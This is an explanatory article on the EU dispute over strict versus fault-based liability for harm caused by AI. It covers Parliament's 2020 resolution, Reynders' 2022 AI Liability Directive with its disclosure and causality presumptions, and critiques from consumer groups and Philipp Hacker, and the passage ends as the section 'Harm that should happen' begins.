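# Strict or fault-based liability for AI in the EU: the dispute over Didier Reynders' proposals

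## Two kinds of liability, and Parliament's request of October 2020

Civil liability law determines who pays when one party's activity injures another person or damages their property. In the European Union, member states write most of these rules, and the EU's institutions have disagreed for years over whether harm from artificial intelligence needs common ones. The dispute is mainly over which of two old legal approaches to use: making a company pay only if it was careless, or making it pay because it ran the risk. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for the second approach for the most dangerous AI systems. The European Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws, responded in September 2022 with a milder draft based on carelessness, the work of its justice commissioner, Didier Reynders. The Commission withdrew that draft in 2025, and calls for a liability law resumed in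 autumn 2026.

### Fault, risk and defect

Fault-based liability makes a defendant pay only if it failed to take the care the law requires and that failure caused the harm. A standard example is a driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a text message. The pedestrian has to prove that she was injured, that the driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Lawyers call this duty the burden of proof, and whoever carries it loses if a required fact stays unproven. If the driver was careful and the accident happened anyway, the pedestrian bears her own loss.

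Strict liability, also called no-fault liability, makes a defendant pay for harm from a risk it controls, however careful it was. Traditionally, it applies to the keeper of a dangerous animal. A bite victim has to prove the bite and whose animal it was, and the keeper can't escape liability by showing that the fence was sound and the lead short. Many European countries apply the same rule to cars. The rationale is that the owner exposes strangers to a risk, has some control over it and benefits from it, not that owning a car is wrong.

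The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, which a new directive replaced in 2024, falls between the two. As Axel Voss (2020), a German member of the European Parliament, summarised it in a factsheet, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, but the victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. The directive covers producers, not companies that merely run a fleet of robots they bought elsewhere. A victim who wants money from such a company depends on national law and usually has to prove fault.

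AI makes that proof harder. If a delivery robot swerves on a pavement and breaks a passer-by's leg, the fleet company may have skipped an update or sent the robot down a street it could not handle. A supplier may have sold a bad sensor, a map service may have sent wrong data, or a hacker may have got in. Or the software, which learned from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, may have encountered a scene unlike anything in its training and reacted in a way nobody intended. Because the software is opaque, even an expert may be unable to tell afterwards which of these happened. Because it is autonomous, the fleet company can argue that none of its staff did anything. With so many contributors, each can blame another, while the injured passer-by has to pay for experts and lacks the records they need to examine.

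Strict liability makes most of this inquiry unnecessary, since she knows which machine hit her. It does not help her if the collision itself is in doubt, for instance if the fleet company insists that she tripped before the robot reached her.

EU lawmakers took much of their thinking on this from *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent body set up by the Commission. The group concluded that national law gave victims at least basic protection, but that AI could leave some of them without compensation they ought to get. It recommended strict liability for whoever operates technology that puts others at increased risk, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. Other users would keep the ordinary duties of care to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it.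 The group would have moved the burden of proving fault onto the defendant only where proof was disproportionately difficult or costly. It also wanted missing records to create a rebuttable presumption against the defendant, which a court would accept as true until the defendant disproved it.

### What each rule does to incentives

Liability also matters before any accident, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Zech (2021), in *Liability for AI*, treats this as the main function of liability rules, but adds that the liable party must be able to control the risk.

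Fault-based and strict liability create different incentives even if courts get every fact right. In a purely illustrative example, an activity is worth €800 to its operator and causes €1,000 of expected harm, averaged over good and bad luck. Care that costs €600 cuts the expected harm to €300. The law in this example requires that care because it prevents €700 of harm, more than it costs.

| Operator's choice | Operator's result, fault-based liability | Operator's result, strict liability | Result for society |
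|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on without care | −€200 | −€200 | −€200 |
| Carry on with care | +€200 | −€100 | −€100 |
| Stop | €0 | €0 | €0 |

Under fault-based liability, the careful operator keeps €200 and owes nothing for the remaining €300 of harm, which the victims bear. It therefore continues the activity, even though society as a whole loses €100. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the remaining harm as well as the care, so it stops. Both rules give an operator that continues a reason to take care, but only strict liability also makes it consider whether the activity is worth doing at all.

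That is an advantage only if the operator's €800 is the whole benefit. Suppose the activity is also worth €250 to people who pay nothing for it, such as residents whose streets are quieter because drones have replaced vans. If the operator takes care, society now gains €150. Under strict liability the operator would still lose €100 and so still stops, whereas under fault-based liability the useful activity would have continued. This is the main economic reason to worry that strict liability holds back innovation. The worry is weaker the more of the benefit operators can charge for, but with a new technology they plausibly can't charge for all of it, because everybody else learns from the first users' mistakes.

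But the example assumes that victims can always prove carelessness, which makes fault-based liability look better than it is. If only one claim in five succeeds, an operator who takes no care expects to pay €200 instead of €1,000. It keeps €600, three times what the careful operator earns. With these numbers, carelessness is more profitable whenever fewer than 60% of claims succeed. So if AI makes fault hard enough to prove, fault-based liability also stops inducing operators to take care. A legislator can respond with strict liability or by easing the burden of proof. Parliament asked for both, for different groups of systems.

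### The resolution of 20 October 2020

Parliament cannot formally propose an EU law, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it ask the Commission for one. Parliament made its request in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution with a complete draft regulation of fifteen articles attached. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive leaves each state to write its own version. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary. Voss was the rapporteur, the member who drafts the text and negotiates it with the other parties. The Legal Affairs Committee had already backed the resolution by 23 to 0, with one abstention, as Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative* reported.

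The draft regulation concerns claims against the "operator". Following the expert group, Article 3 defines two kinds. The frontend operator has a degree of control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its use. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support. For a driverless taxi, the frontend operator might be the taxi company and the backend operator the firm that keeps the driving software up to date. Parliament compared the operator's position with that of a car owner. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020), the draft report of 4 May, had referred to the owner of "a car or pet" and had left the backend operator to the rules for producers. The adopted text covers the backend operator unless the Product Liability Directive already does.

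If a system has several operators, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them. The operator who pays can then recover shares from the others according to how much control each had. The expert group had preferred strict liability for whichever operator had more control. Parliament's version is better for victims because they do not have to work out how control was divided before they sue.

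Article 4 makes operators of listed high-risk AI systems strictly liable. They cannot escape liability by proving that they were diligent or by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Their only defence under the article is force majeure, which in law generally means an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. Article 10 reduces the award if the victim shares the blame and removes it if the victim is solely to blame.

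Operators of listed systems must also carry insurance, as car owners do. An existing compulsory policy is enough if it covers the same amounts. Parliament admitted that insurers had little data on AI risks and that premiums might be too high, and it asked the Commission to work on this with the industry. Like Voss, it rejected a publicly funded EU compensation fund. Zech is more open to collective solutions, and suggests that social insurance might cover cases where it is unclear who controls the risk.

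Which systems, then, are high-risk? Article 3 defines the term as a significant potential to cause harm in a way that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". For strict liability under Article 4, however, the system must also appear on an exhaustive list in the Annex, and the adopted Annex names no systems at all. Under its heading there is only an ellipsis. Voss's draft had listed five types:

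- unmanned aircraft
- vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, which drive themselves without a human ready to take over
- autonomous traffic management systems
- autonomous robots
- autonomous devices for cleaning public places

The 626 members who voted for strict liability had not settled which AI systems it would cover. Someone still had to write the first list of those systems, and the proposal's commercial effects depended on it. The Commission would then have reviewed the list at least every six months and amended it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

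Article 5 caps compensation at €2 million for death or injury and at €1 million for property damage or "significant immaterial harm", which requires a verifiable economic loss. Under the second paragraph, these caps apply to the combined claims from one incident, and every award is reduced in proportion if the total exceeds the cap, although the first paragraph's reference to "an affected person" reads like a limit for each victim. If an autonomous vehicle killed three people and each death caused €1.5 million of compensable loss, the claims would total €4.5 million. The operator would pay €2 million, about €667,000 to each family, and the families would bear the remaining €2.5 million.

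With a limit for each victim, all three families would have received the full €1.5 million. They would also have received it under Voss's draft, which set ceilings of €10 million and €2 million and clearly stated that these were totals. Parliament lowered the figures and reworded the first paragraph around a single victim but left the second almost unchanged, so the contradiction looks like an editing accident. (Article 6 contains another, since it refers injury claims to the lower, €1 million ceiling.) A total cap of €2 million weakens the incentive argument for strict liability, because an operator that pays €2 million for a €4.5 million accident does not bear the full cost of its activity. For large accidents, Parliament only encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds.

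Article 7 sets comparatively generous deadlines for suing. Victims have 30 years from the date of the harm to sue over death or injury. For property damage and immaterial harm, the limit is 10 years from the loss or 30 years from the operation that caused it, whichever ends first.

Article 8 keeps fault-based liability for AI systems that are not on the list, but the court presumes that the operator was careless unless the operator proves otherwise. The victim still has to show that the system caused the harm. The operator can avoid liability by proving that the system was activated without its knowledge despite all reasonable precautions. Or it can prove that it took all four of the required steps, which are choosing a suitable system, putting it into operation properly, monitoring it and regularly installing all available updates. National law sets the amount of compensation and the deadline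 for suing.

This went well beyond the expert group, which had wanted to shift the burden of proof only where proof was unreasonably hard. It also covers ordinary households, so someone whose robot lawnmower wrecks a neighbour's flower bed is an operator and would have to account for its updates. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, soften this by adjusting the duties of care according to whether the operator is a consumer or a professional. Article 8 does make the operator liable without fault in one case, when a hacker tampers with the system and cannot be found or cannot pay.

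### Voss's case, and an objection

In his draft, Voss, a member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), expressed "faith in the existing liability regimes", with a single exception for the people who put AI systems to use. Victims could already bring product liability claims against manufacturers and ordinary fault-based claims against hackers. But many claims against operators would fail because victims could not prove fault, and a bystander in a public place has no contract to fall back on. In the EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020), Voss argued that driverless cars and delivery drones "endanger an unpredictable number of innocent people", so whoever deploys them should pay "much like the owner of a car or a dangerous animal". The EPP Group (2020) said in a statement published the day before the vote that operators of high-risk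 AI should be liable "when there is neither a defect nor a fault".

The rest of his case was about business. He wanted a balance between "legal certainty and leaving enough leeway for innovation", and he warned against overregulation as often as he warned about accidents. His draft asked for a five-year transition period during which companies could work under the old rules. Before the vote he put it more starkly, saying "Our economic survival is at stake" (Agence Europe, *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*).

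The argument that strict liability can benefit companies is reasonable. Under fault-based liability, a company does not know what a court will later think it should have done, and the answer can differ between member states. Under Voss's scheme, it would know that it was liable up to a fixed amount under one EU-wide rule, and it could insure that amount. The adopted text gives companies less certainty than the draft did because its list of systems subject to strict liability is empty. Parliament also wanted strict liability for unlisted systems that had caused repeated serious incidents. If the Commission then listed such a system, the listing would apply retroactively from the first of those incidents. An operator could therefore become strictly liable for an accident that happened when insurance was not compulsory.

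The most telling academic criticism concerns immaterial harm, which Voss's draft had excluded on the ground that anti-discrimination and consumer law deal with it better. Strict liability suits bodily injury because the law protects everyone's body against everyone else, so a court need only ask who caused the injury. The law offers no comparable general protection against disappointment or lost opportunities. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan to a man who could not have repaid it, and his business closes. He can show that the system caused him a serious setback and a measurable loss. If that system were on the list, the bank would owe him compensation even though its decision was correct and nobody discriminated against him. Claims of this kind have no obvious limit, and insurers would struggle to price them.

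The best reply is that the system would probably never be on the list. High risk is defined in terms of random harm, which the recitals illustrate with strangers on a public square, in contrast to people who have agreed to the system's use. A loan applicant does not fit that description well. If the system were not listed, the bank could defend itself by proving that it had taken care. This reply defends the scheme as a whole but not really the clause. Under the same recitals, the Commission would weigh effects on fundamental rights when judging severity, which could bring credit or recruitment systems back in, and if the list only ever contained drones and robots, the clause would have little effect. Parliament itself seems to have had doubts, since it asked the Commission to examine whether the law should cover immaterial harm at all.

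The resolution did not bind the Commission, which later rejected its central idea. In October 2020, however, the two institutions still seemed to have similar aims. Agence Europe reported that Reynders had confirmed at an online seminar six days before the vote that the Commission intended to legislate on AI, including liability, as early as 2021.

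## Reynders' proposal of September 2022: fault, disclosure and presumptions

After Parliament's resolution, the Commission decided to keep fault-based liability but make it easier for victims to prove their case, and to reconsider strict liability for the operators of dangerous AI systems some years later. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), proposed on 28 September, keeps each member state's definition of fault and changes only how victims prove certain facts. On the same day, the Commission proposed a new Product Liability Directive, which would cover software.

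### The consultation and the three options

The Commission had consulted the public between October 2021 and January 2022 and received 233 responses on AI. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), a staff document that accompanied the proposal, the respondents included 94 EU citizens, 92 companies and business associations, and seven consumer organisations. Citizens, NGOs and academics mostly wanted EU-wide strict liability for AI that could seriously injure the public, while most businesses opposed it.

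The detailed results are more mixed, partly because the Commission asked about two versions. One was a uniform EU rule, which 77% of citizens supported and no consumer organisation did. The other was an EU minimum that member states could exceed, which consumer organisations supported by four to three. Among businesses, 70% opposed a minimum rule but only 42% opposed a uniform one, so part of their objection was to having different rules in different countries. Nearly all of the nine small companies that replied individually supported strict liability. Google did not support it, and *Towards a New Regime of Civil Liability for AI Systems* (Lodie, Celis Juarez and Karathanasis, 2022) quotes the company's warning, from an earlier round of comments, of a "profound chilling effect on innovation".

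All of these respondents were volunteers, so the percentages are not a representative poll of European opinion. The staff also made at least one mistake in reporting them, writing in one passage that 54% of businesses agreed that AI can leave victims less protected and in another that the same 54% disagreed.

The impact assessment compared three options:

1. easier proof for victims
2. easier proof, plus strict liability for professional operators of certain high-risk uses, possibly with compulsory insurance
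3. easier proof now, with a later review of whether to add strict liability and insurance

Options 1 and 3 each scored 24 points. Option 2 scored 21 because it lost one point each on legal certainty, coherence with existing law and proportionality. Options 1 and 3 would have changed the law in exactly the same way, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks such assessments inside the Commission, had complained that the two looked identical and asked for equal scores. The Commission chose option 3 largely for political reasons, because that option at least acknowledged what Parliament and most non-business respondents wanted. The Commission wrote in the proposal's explanatory memorandum that option 3 "ranks highest" and did not mention the tie.

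The Commission gave three main reasons for not proposing strict liability straight away. National traditions in this area of law differ widely. The products that might justify strict liability, such as highly autonomous machines operating among the public, were not yet widely on sale. Heavier liability might also slow the adoption of AI.

The second reason is the best of the three. Without products or accidents to study, it was hard to say which systems the rule should cover, and Parliament had failed to specify them. But if few such products existed, strict liability would have burdened few companies, and those companies would have known the rule before investing.

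The Commission's own figures, though rough, give little support to the fear about adoption. Its staff estimated that easier proof would add €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year to liability insurance premiums across the EU. Strict liability would add €8.89 million to €26.82 million, or €12.44 million to €37.57 million if insurance were also compulsory. Policyholders were already paying about €42 billion a year for general liability insurance. The staff reached these estimates by assuming that premiums for AI risks would rise by 15%, 25% or 35%, and a small robotics company could pay much more than the totals suggest.

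The most quoted number in the proposal is a gain of €500 million to €1.1 billion in the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. The staff calculated it by assuming that the directive would enlarge the part of the market affected by unclear and divergent liability rules by 5%. The result implies that they expected this part to be worth about €10 billion to €22 billion. The figure doesn't measure compensation or accidents avoided. The 5% came from a study that had modelled easier proof together with strict liability. The staff argued that legal certainty accounted for most of the benefit and would follow from easier proof alone. That may be right, but the estimate can't show that leaving out strict liability was the better choice. The directive would also have had little time to affect the market of 2025, because member states would have had two years to write it into national law.

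The Commission also rejected the presumption of fault that Parliament wanted for unlisted systems. It said it aimed to give victims of AI the same protection as victims of other technologies, and argued that a general reversal of the burden of proof would give them more. It also cited the 63% of businesses that opposed such a shift. Citing that figure is awkward because elsewhere in the impact assessment the staff wrote that companies' interest in preserving gaps in compensation "should not define public policy".

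Equal protection is a reasonable aim, but the result depends on what AI is compared with. A pedestrian knocked over by a human courier usually has to prove fault, so on that comparison a delivery robot should not be subject to strict liability. Parliament had chosen the comparison with cars, where an injured pedestrian usually does not have to prove fault.

### What Reynders argued in public

In the Commission's press release, reposted as EuPC's *New liability rules on products and AI* (2022), Reynders said that drones and AI-run delivery services "can only work when consumers feel safe and protected". He presented consumer protection as a condition for successful innovation. His statement covered both of that day's proposals. It did not explain why operators should be liable only for fault, which the Commission explained in its documents.

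Reynders' examples were close to the ones Voss had used to argue for strict liability. The argument from trust does not support fault-based liability, because behavioural research cited in the European Commission's impact assessment found that people are more likely to see strict liability for AI as predictable and transparent. The case for Reynders' proposal therefore has to rest on cost, timing and what member states would accept.

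### Article 3: how a victim gets the evidence

The AI Act, still a draft in 2022, would require companies to keep records about high-risk AI systems but would not let victims see them. Under Article 3 of the proposed directive, courts could order the disclosure of relevant records, but only for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. They could order this from the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, from anyone who has taken on the provider's duties, or from the user.

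A victim who has not yet sued must first ask the company for the evidence. If it refuses, she can go to court with enough facts to make a claim for damages plausible. She doesn't have to prove the claim at this stage, but a bare suspicion is not enough. Once she has sued, she can also seek records from companies that are not defendants, provided she has first made all proportionate attempts to get them from the defendant. The court can also order a company to preserve evidence.

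The court may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, which might mean a few minutes of a robot's log instead of all its software. It must consider trade secrets in that assessment, but it can still order their disclosure and limit who sees the documents or attends the hearing. Lodie and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that companies can keep trade secrets from disclosure.

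If a defendant does not comply with the order, the court presumes that it breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant can still show that it met that duty. As Article 3 is worded, the presumption applies only to a defendant in a claim for damages. It does not apply to a company that has only refused the victim's first, private request, or to a third party.

The sanction also applies only when the defendant withholds evidence "at its disposal". The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had wanted missing records to count against the defendant, but a company that never kept a log cannot be sanctioned under Article 3 for failing to disclose it.

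There was also some confusion about which victims could use Article 3. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022) gives the example of a delivery-drone operator that ignores the instructions for use. Yet in the impact assessment, the Commission's staff had named autonomous drones as an example of AI that the AI Act's requirements did not cover. If the staff were right, a person injured by that drone could not have obtained an order under Article 3.

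### Article 4: the one link that the court presumes

When an AI system injures someone through a company's carelessness, there are two causal links to prove. The carelessness leads the system to produce a harmful output, or to fail to produce a necessary one, and this in turn causes the damage. Article 4 contains a presumption of causality for the link between the fault and the output only. It applies if three conditions are all met:

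1. The defendant was at fault because it breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The victim must prove this unless the court already presumes it under Article 3.
2. In the circumstances, it is reasonably likely that the fault influenced the output.
3. The output, or the lack of one, caused the damage. The victim must prove this too.

(Lodie and colleagues describe these as three separate ways to trigger the presumption, which would make the proposal far more generous than it was.)

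According to the recitals, for example, a breach is reasonably likely to have influenced what a machine did if a company ran the machine outside its permitted area and it caused damage there, but not if the company merely failed to file a document with an authority.

How much the presumption helps a victim depends on the national standard of proof, which the directive leaves unchanged. It helps a lot where courts require near-certainty about causation. It may add little where causation need only be more likely than not, because a victim who can show that an influence was "reasonably likely" may already be close to winning.

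For providers of high-risk systems, only five kinds of failure count as fault under the first condition:

- training, validation or testing data that do not meet the AI Act's quality criteria
- a design that is not transparent enough
- a design that does not allow effective human oversight
- inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity
- failure to correct, withdraw or recall the system immediately when necessary

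The court must also consider the steps the provider took to manage risks. Failure to keep logs is not on the list, although missing logs may prevent the victim from proving the other failures. For users of high-risk systems, fault includes failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions, failing to suspend it when appropriate, and feeding it irrelevant data. According to the recitals, a breach of other duties in EU or national law can also count against them.

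Even when the three conditions are met, the presumption has limits. For a high-risk system, it does not apply if the defendant shows that the victim can reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. This gives companies a reason to keep good records and share them. For any other system, it applies only if the court finds the link excessively difficult to prove. The presumption applies to someone using AI privately only if they materially interfered with how the system operated, or if they were required and able to set its operating conditions and failed to do so. The owner of a robot lawnmower who simply switches it on would not face the presumption, whereas Parliament would have made him prove that he had been careful. Any defendant can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that something else caused the output.

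The directive does not apply where an AI system only advised a person who then made the decision. In the Commission's view, if a doctor acts on a mistaken AI diagnosis, the victim can trace the damage to the doctor in the ordinary way.

### When the Commission would reconsider strict liability

Article 5 requires the Commission to review the directive and report on whether certain operators should be liable without fault and whether they need insurance. The Commission's press release put this review "five years after the entry into force", but under Article 5 and recital 31 the five years run from the end of the transposition period, the time member states have to adopt national rules. Article 7 sets that at two years after entry into force. The review would therefore be due seven years after entry into force, although the periods were in square brackets and open to negotiation.

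If the directive had entered into force on 1 January 2024, for instance, national rules would have been due by 1 January 2026 and the review by 1 January 2031. The Commission would have had to propose a new law only "where appropriate", and Parliament and the member states would still have had to negotiate it, so strict liability could hardly have applied before the mid-2030s. Member states would have had to send the Commission data every year, so the Commission would have had more evidence for the review than it had in 2022.

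### A delivery robot injures a pedestrian

Suppose a company runs delivery robots bought from a manufacturer. One evening a robot fails to stop for a pedestrian and breaks her wrist, causing her losses of €15,000. Under the instructions for use, the robot must not operate in poor light.

The impact assessment contains a similar case, in which a cleaning robot hits a colourful pushchair parked in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner. Commission experts listed seven possible causes. They thought an expert with the logs could probably establish that the robot had not detected the pushchair, but perhaps not why. The staff also estimated that technical expertise costs a victim about €4,100 more on average when AI is involved, and that easier proof would save about €2,000 of this. That saving could make a €15,000 claim worth pursuing in court.

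If the robot is a high-risk system, the Commission's proposal would help the pedestrian get evidence and establish causation. She asks the company for the log and the instructions, and it refuses. She takes her medical report and a witness statement to court, and the judge orders the company to disclose the relevant records. They show that the robot was running in lower light than the instructions allowed. This breached a duty meant to protect people like her, and the low light is reasonably likely to have affected the robot's ability to detect her. She also proves that the robot hit her because it did not stop. The court then presumes that the company's breach caused the robot's failure to stop. The company can rebut this presumption by proving, for example, that somebody had pushed the robot into her.

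If the company had defied the disclosure order, the court would have presumed the breach as well. If the robot were not high-risk, she could not use Article 3 and would depend on whatever disclosure national law offered. She would have to prove the carelessness herself, and the court would presume the causal link only if it found the link excessively hard for her to prove.

| Rule | What the pedestrian must prove, besides her losses | Does the company pay if it did nothing wrong? |
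|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault law | The company's fault, and that it caused her injury | No |
| Parliament, listed system | That the robot caused her injury | Yes, up to the cap, except in cases of force majeure |
| Parliament, unlisted system | That the robot caused her injury | No, if it proves that it took care |
| Commission, high-risk system | The company's fault, with access to its records; that the fault reasonably likely influenced the robot; that the robot's output caused her injury | No |
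| Commission, other system | The same, without access under Article 3, and only if the court finds the link between fault and output excessively hard to prove; otherwise she proves that link in full | No |

Now suppose the accident happened in daylight. The company had chosen a suitable robot, installed every update and monitored it properly, but the robot mistook the pedestrian's patterned coat for the poster behind her. Disclosure would only confirm that the company had been careful. Without fault, the presumption of causality would not apply, and she would get nothing from the company under the Commission's proposal. Under Parliament's scheme, the company would have to pay her only if delivery robots were on the list.

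The schemes also differ when nobody can establish whether the company was careful, perhaps because the records are missing. Under Parliament's rule for unlisted systems, the company loses because it cannot show that it was careful. Under the Commission's proposal, the pedestrian generally loses because she has to establish fault.

The Commission's best answer is that she could still sue the manufacturer for a defective product. In the pushchair case, its staff thought it should not be difficult to prove that a robot that hits a stationary pushchair is defective, and the coat case looks similar. The gap in the proposal is therefore smaller than it appears in the table. But the 1985 Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer avoid liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, or if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. A robot that occasionally injures someone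 might also not be defective, if it is as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

In such a case, the outcome would depend on where the pedestrian was hit. The directive sets only minimum rules, so a member state could keep or introduce strict liability and make the company pay. In a state without strict liability, she would bear the loss herself, even though the Commission had justified the directive partly as a way to avoid 27 different liability regimes.

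## Too weak or unnecessary: the criticism from 2022 to 2024

Consumer organisations criticised the Commission's compromise for postponing the strict liability they wanted, while Europe's main business federation objected even to the easier burden of proof. Both sides often objected to the same articles.

### What consumer organisations found too weak

BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, responded on the day of the proposal with *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022). In it, deputy director general Ursula Pachl predicted that consumers would find the new rules "practically impossible" to use, because they would have to prove that a company running an opaque system had been careless. She said consumers would be better protected against a lawnmower that shreds their shoes than against a credit scoring system that discriminates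 against them.

The comparison changes both the defendant and the harm. The owner of the shoes is suing a manufacturer over damaged property, whereas the credit applicant is suing a company that only uses the system, and for discrimination. If a gardening firm's mower had shredded the shoes, a claim against the firm would usually have depended on fault too. Even against the manufacturer, the shoes would have had to be expensive, because the 1985 Product Liability Directive still had a €500 threshold for property damage, which the Commission was proposing to abolish. Still, Pachl was right that the credit applicant would have the harder case.

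vzbv's *Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022), from the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, explains why in more detail. Take a woman whose job application is rejected by screening software. She may not know that the employer used AI, let alone that the AI Act classes the system as high-risk, which she has to show before a court can order disclosure. If the company refuses to hand over its records, she has to show a court that her claim is plausible, although she knows only about her own rejection and not how the software treated everyone else. If she gets the records, she needs an expert to read them, and she still doesn't know whether she will win. vzbv concluded that few consumers would take that risk for a modest sum, so careless companies would keep their advantage over careful ones.

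This is persuasive for discrimination and much less so for physical injury. vzbv itself accepted that a person hurt by an obviously malfunctioning robot might be able to show that her claim was plausible. She could then use the disclosure rules to get the logs. vzbv also welcomed the part of the proposal that would have let consumer organisations bring representative actions. These would have reduced the cost problem, because one expert's report can serve many victims.

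AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, called the proposal a "protection programme" for developers and users of AI. It expected companies to contest disclosure orders, so victims would wait a long time for a final decision. It also complained that carelessness would lead to liability only if the company had broken a rule meant to prevent exactly the damage that occurred. This overstates the problem, because the condition limited only the presumption of causality, and a victim who could not meet it could still have proved causation under national law.

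All these objections concern evidence, and better drafting could have met many of them. But under fault-based liability, disclosure does not help a victim if the company was careful. vzbv therefore asked for strict liability, especially for high-risk uses, together with compulsory insurance. It compared self-learning systems to animals, which their keepers cannot fully control, and argued that the public could hardly trust a technology if politicians and manufacturers did not trust it enough to accept normal liability. The comparison with animals is a fair argument for strict liability for robots. The argument about trust rests partly on vzbv's mistaken claim that the liability requirements for AI would be lower than for all other products. Manufacturers of AI products would have been subject to the new Product Liability Directive like all other manufacturers, and the AI Liability Directive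 would have applied in addition.

vzbv also wanted strict liability to protect people against surveillance and violations of their personal rights, not only against injury. Whether strict liability suits that kind of harm is the question on which the main academic critic of the proposal parted company with the consumer groups.

### Philipp Hacker's critique

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), a working paper he first posted in November 2022. He thought disclosure and the presumptions were steps in the right direction. But Parliament had asked for strict liability and a general presumption of fault, and the Commission had offered narrow presumptions, each with its own conditions.

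He tests them on a hypothetical case. A woman robs a bank, and the bank runs the security footage through facial recognition software from a company called SmartView. The software wrongly matches the robber to a customer, Ms Smith, and this automatically freezes her assets. She misses payments, owes penalties and loses her home. Only 25% of the images in the software's training data showed women, and both SmartView and the bank knew it.

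Without help, Ms Smith would struggle to win against SmartView. She has no access to the training data. Even if she had, she would need to prove that better data would have prevented the mistake, which is difficult because well-trained systems misidentify people too. Under the Commission's proposal, a court can order SmartView to disclose the data, and if it refuses, the court presumes a breach of duty. If it complies, an expert can find the imbalance, which arguably breaches the AI Act's requirement of representative data. The court then presumes that this breach led to the false match. Hacker adds that SmartView should not be able to rebut this presumption by pointing out that all machine learning systems make some errors, since that would make the presumption worthless.

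So "practically impossible" is too strong for a case like this one, although Ms Smith still has to pay the expert. Hacker also expects companies to answer disclosure orders with masses of inconclusive data, which would make the expert's work more expensive.

Ms Smith's claim against the bank reveals a drafting error in Article 4. Nobody at the bank checked the match before the freeze, which would breach the AI Act if SmartView's instructions required a human check. But Article 4 presumes only that the breach influenced the system's output, and the check would have come after the output. The bank can reply that the software would have produced the same false match even if someone had checked it. Article 4 lacks the presumption Ms Smith needs, which is that a person checking the match would have noticed the mistake and stopped the freeze.

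The directive might not have helped her at all if a bank employee had approved the freeze, because it excluded cases in which an AI system only advises a person. The AI Act requires companies to make human oversight of high-risk systems possible, so Hacker feared that the exclusion would make much of the directive useless. *AI Liability* (Kullas and Harta, 2024), a policy brief for the German think tank cep, offers a partial answer. In December 2023, the European Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could count as an automated decision under data protection law because lenders relied on it so heavily. If courts read the liability directive the same way, a company could not escape it by having an employee approve every result without checking it.

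Hacker's other main objection was to the borrowed definition of high-risk systems. The AI Act classifies systems by their risk to society, whereas liability law concerns harm to individuals. If an application seriously harms five people in a country of a million, its total risk may be too low for the AI Act's list, but those five people still need compensation. The draft AI Act also classed self-driving cars as high-risk but exempted them from its core obligations, so the corresponding parts of Articles 3 and 4 would not have worked for them. With the two laws aligned, companies at least know which records they must keep, and Kullas and Harta preferred alignment for the sake of coherence. They still suggested considering disclosure for all AI systems, since victims face the same difficulty with systems that are not high-risk.

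### How strict is "strict" product liability?

Most of the debate assumed that the Product Liability Directive imposed strict liability and the AI Liability Directive fault-based liability, a contrast that Hacker calls a fiction.

Hacker's argument depends on what counts as a defect. If one robot has a loose wire, that is a manufacturing defect, and the manufacturer is strictly liable even if its quality control was excellent. But if every robot of that model fails to recognise pushchairs, the defect is in the design, and a court will usually ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer one. If the instructions don't mention the weakness, the court asks whether the manufacturer should have warned people. Both questions concern what the manufacturer ought to have done, which is nearly the same as asking whether it was careless. Hacker expects most AI cases to involve design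 or warnings, which seems right, since copies of the same software are normally identical.

AI also makes it hard to set the standard for a defect. In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot crashed into a lorry crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died. Hacker says the system mistook the lorry for a distant bridge, which no human driver in a normal state would have done, but he notes that AI can also avoid mistakes that humans make. A court has to decide whether one error that no human would make is enough to make a system defective, or whether overall performance matters. Hacker would presume a defect if the system performs worse than humans. If it performs better, he would still require the manufacturer to adopt any reasonable safer design.

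Hacker is right about how much victims have to prove, but "fiction" goes a little too far. The court examines the product, so a manufacturer can't escape liability just by showing that its engineers followed sensible procedures. Under the Commission's proposal for the new Product Liability Directive, a court would also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, without the victim having to identify a better design. Hacker's point is more awkward for vzbv, which asked for strict liability for AI "in line with" the new directive. Extending the directive's rules to operators would have given victims less than vzbv seems to have expected.

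### Harm that should happen

Hacker wanted truly strict liability, with no need to prove a defect, but only for high-risk systems that would harm people even if they worked perfectly.

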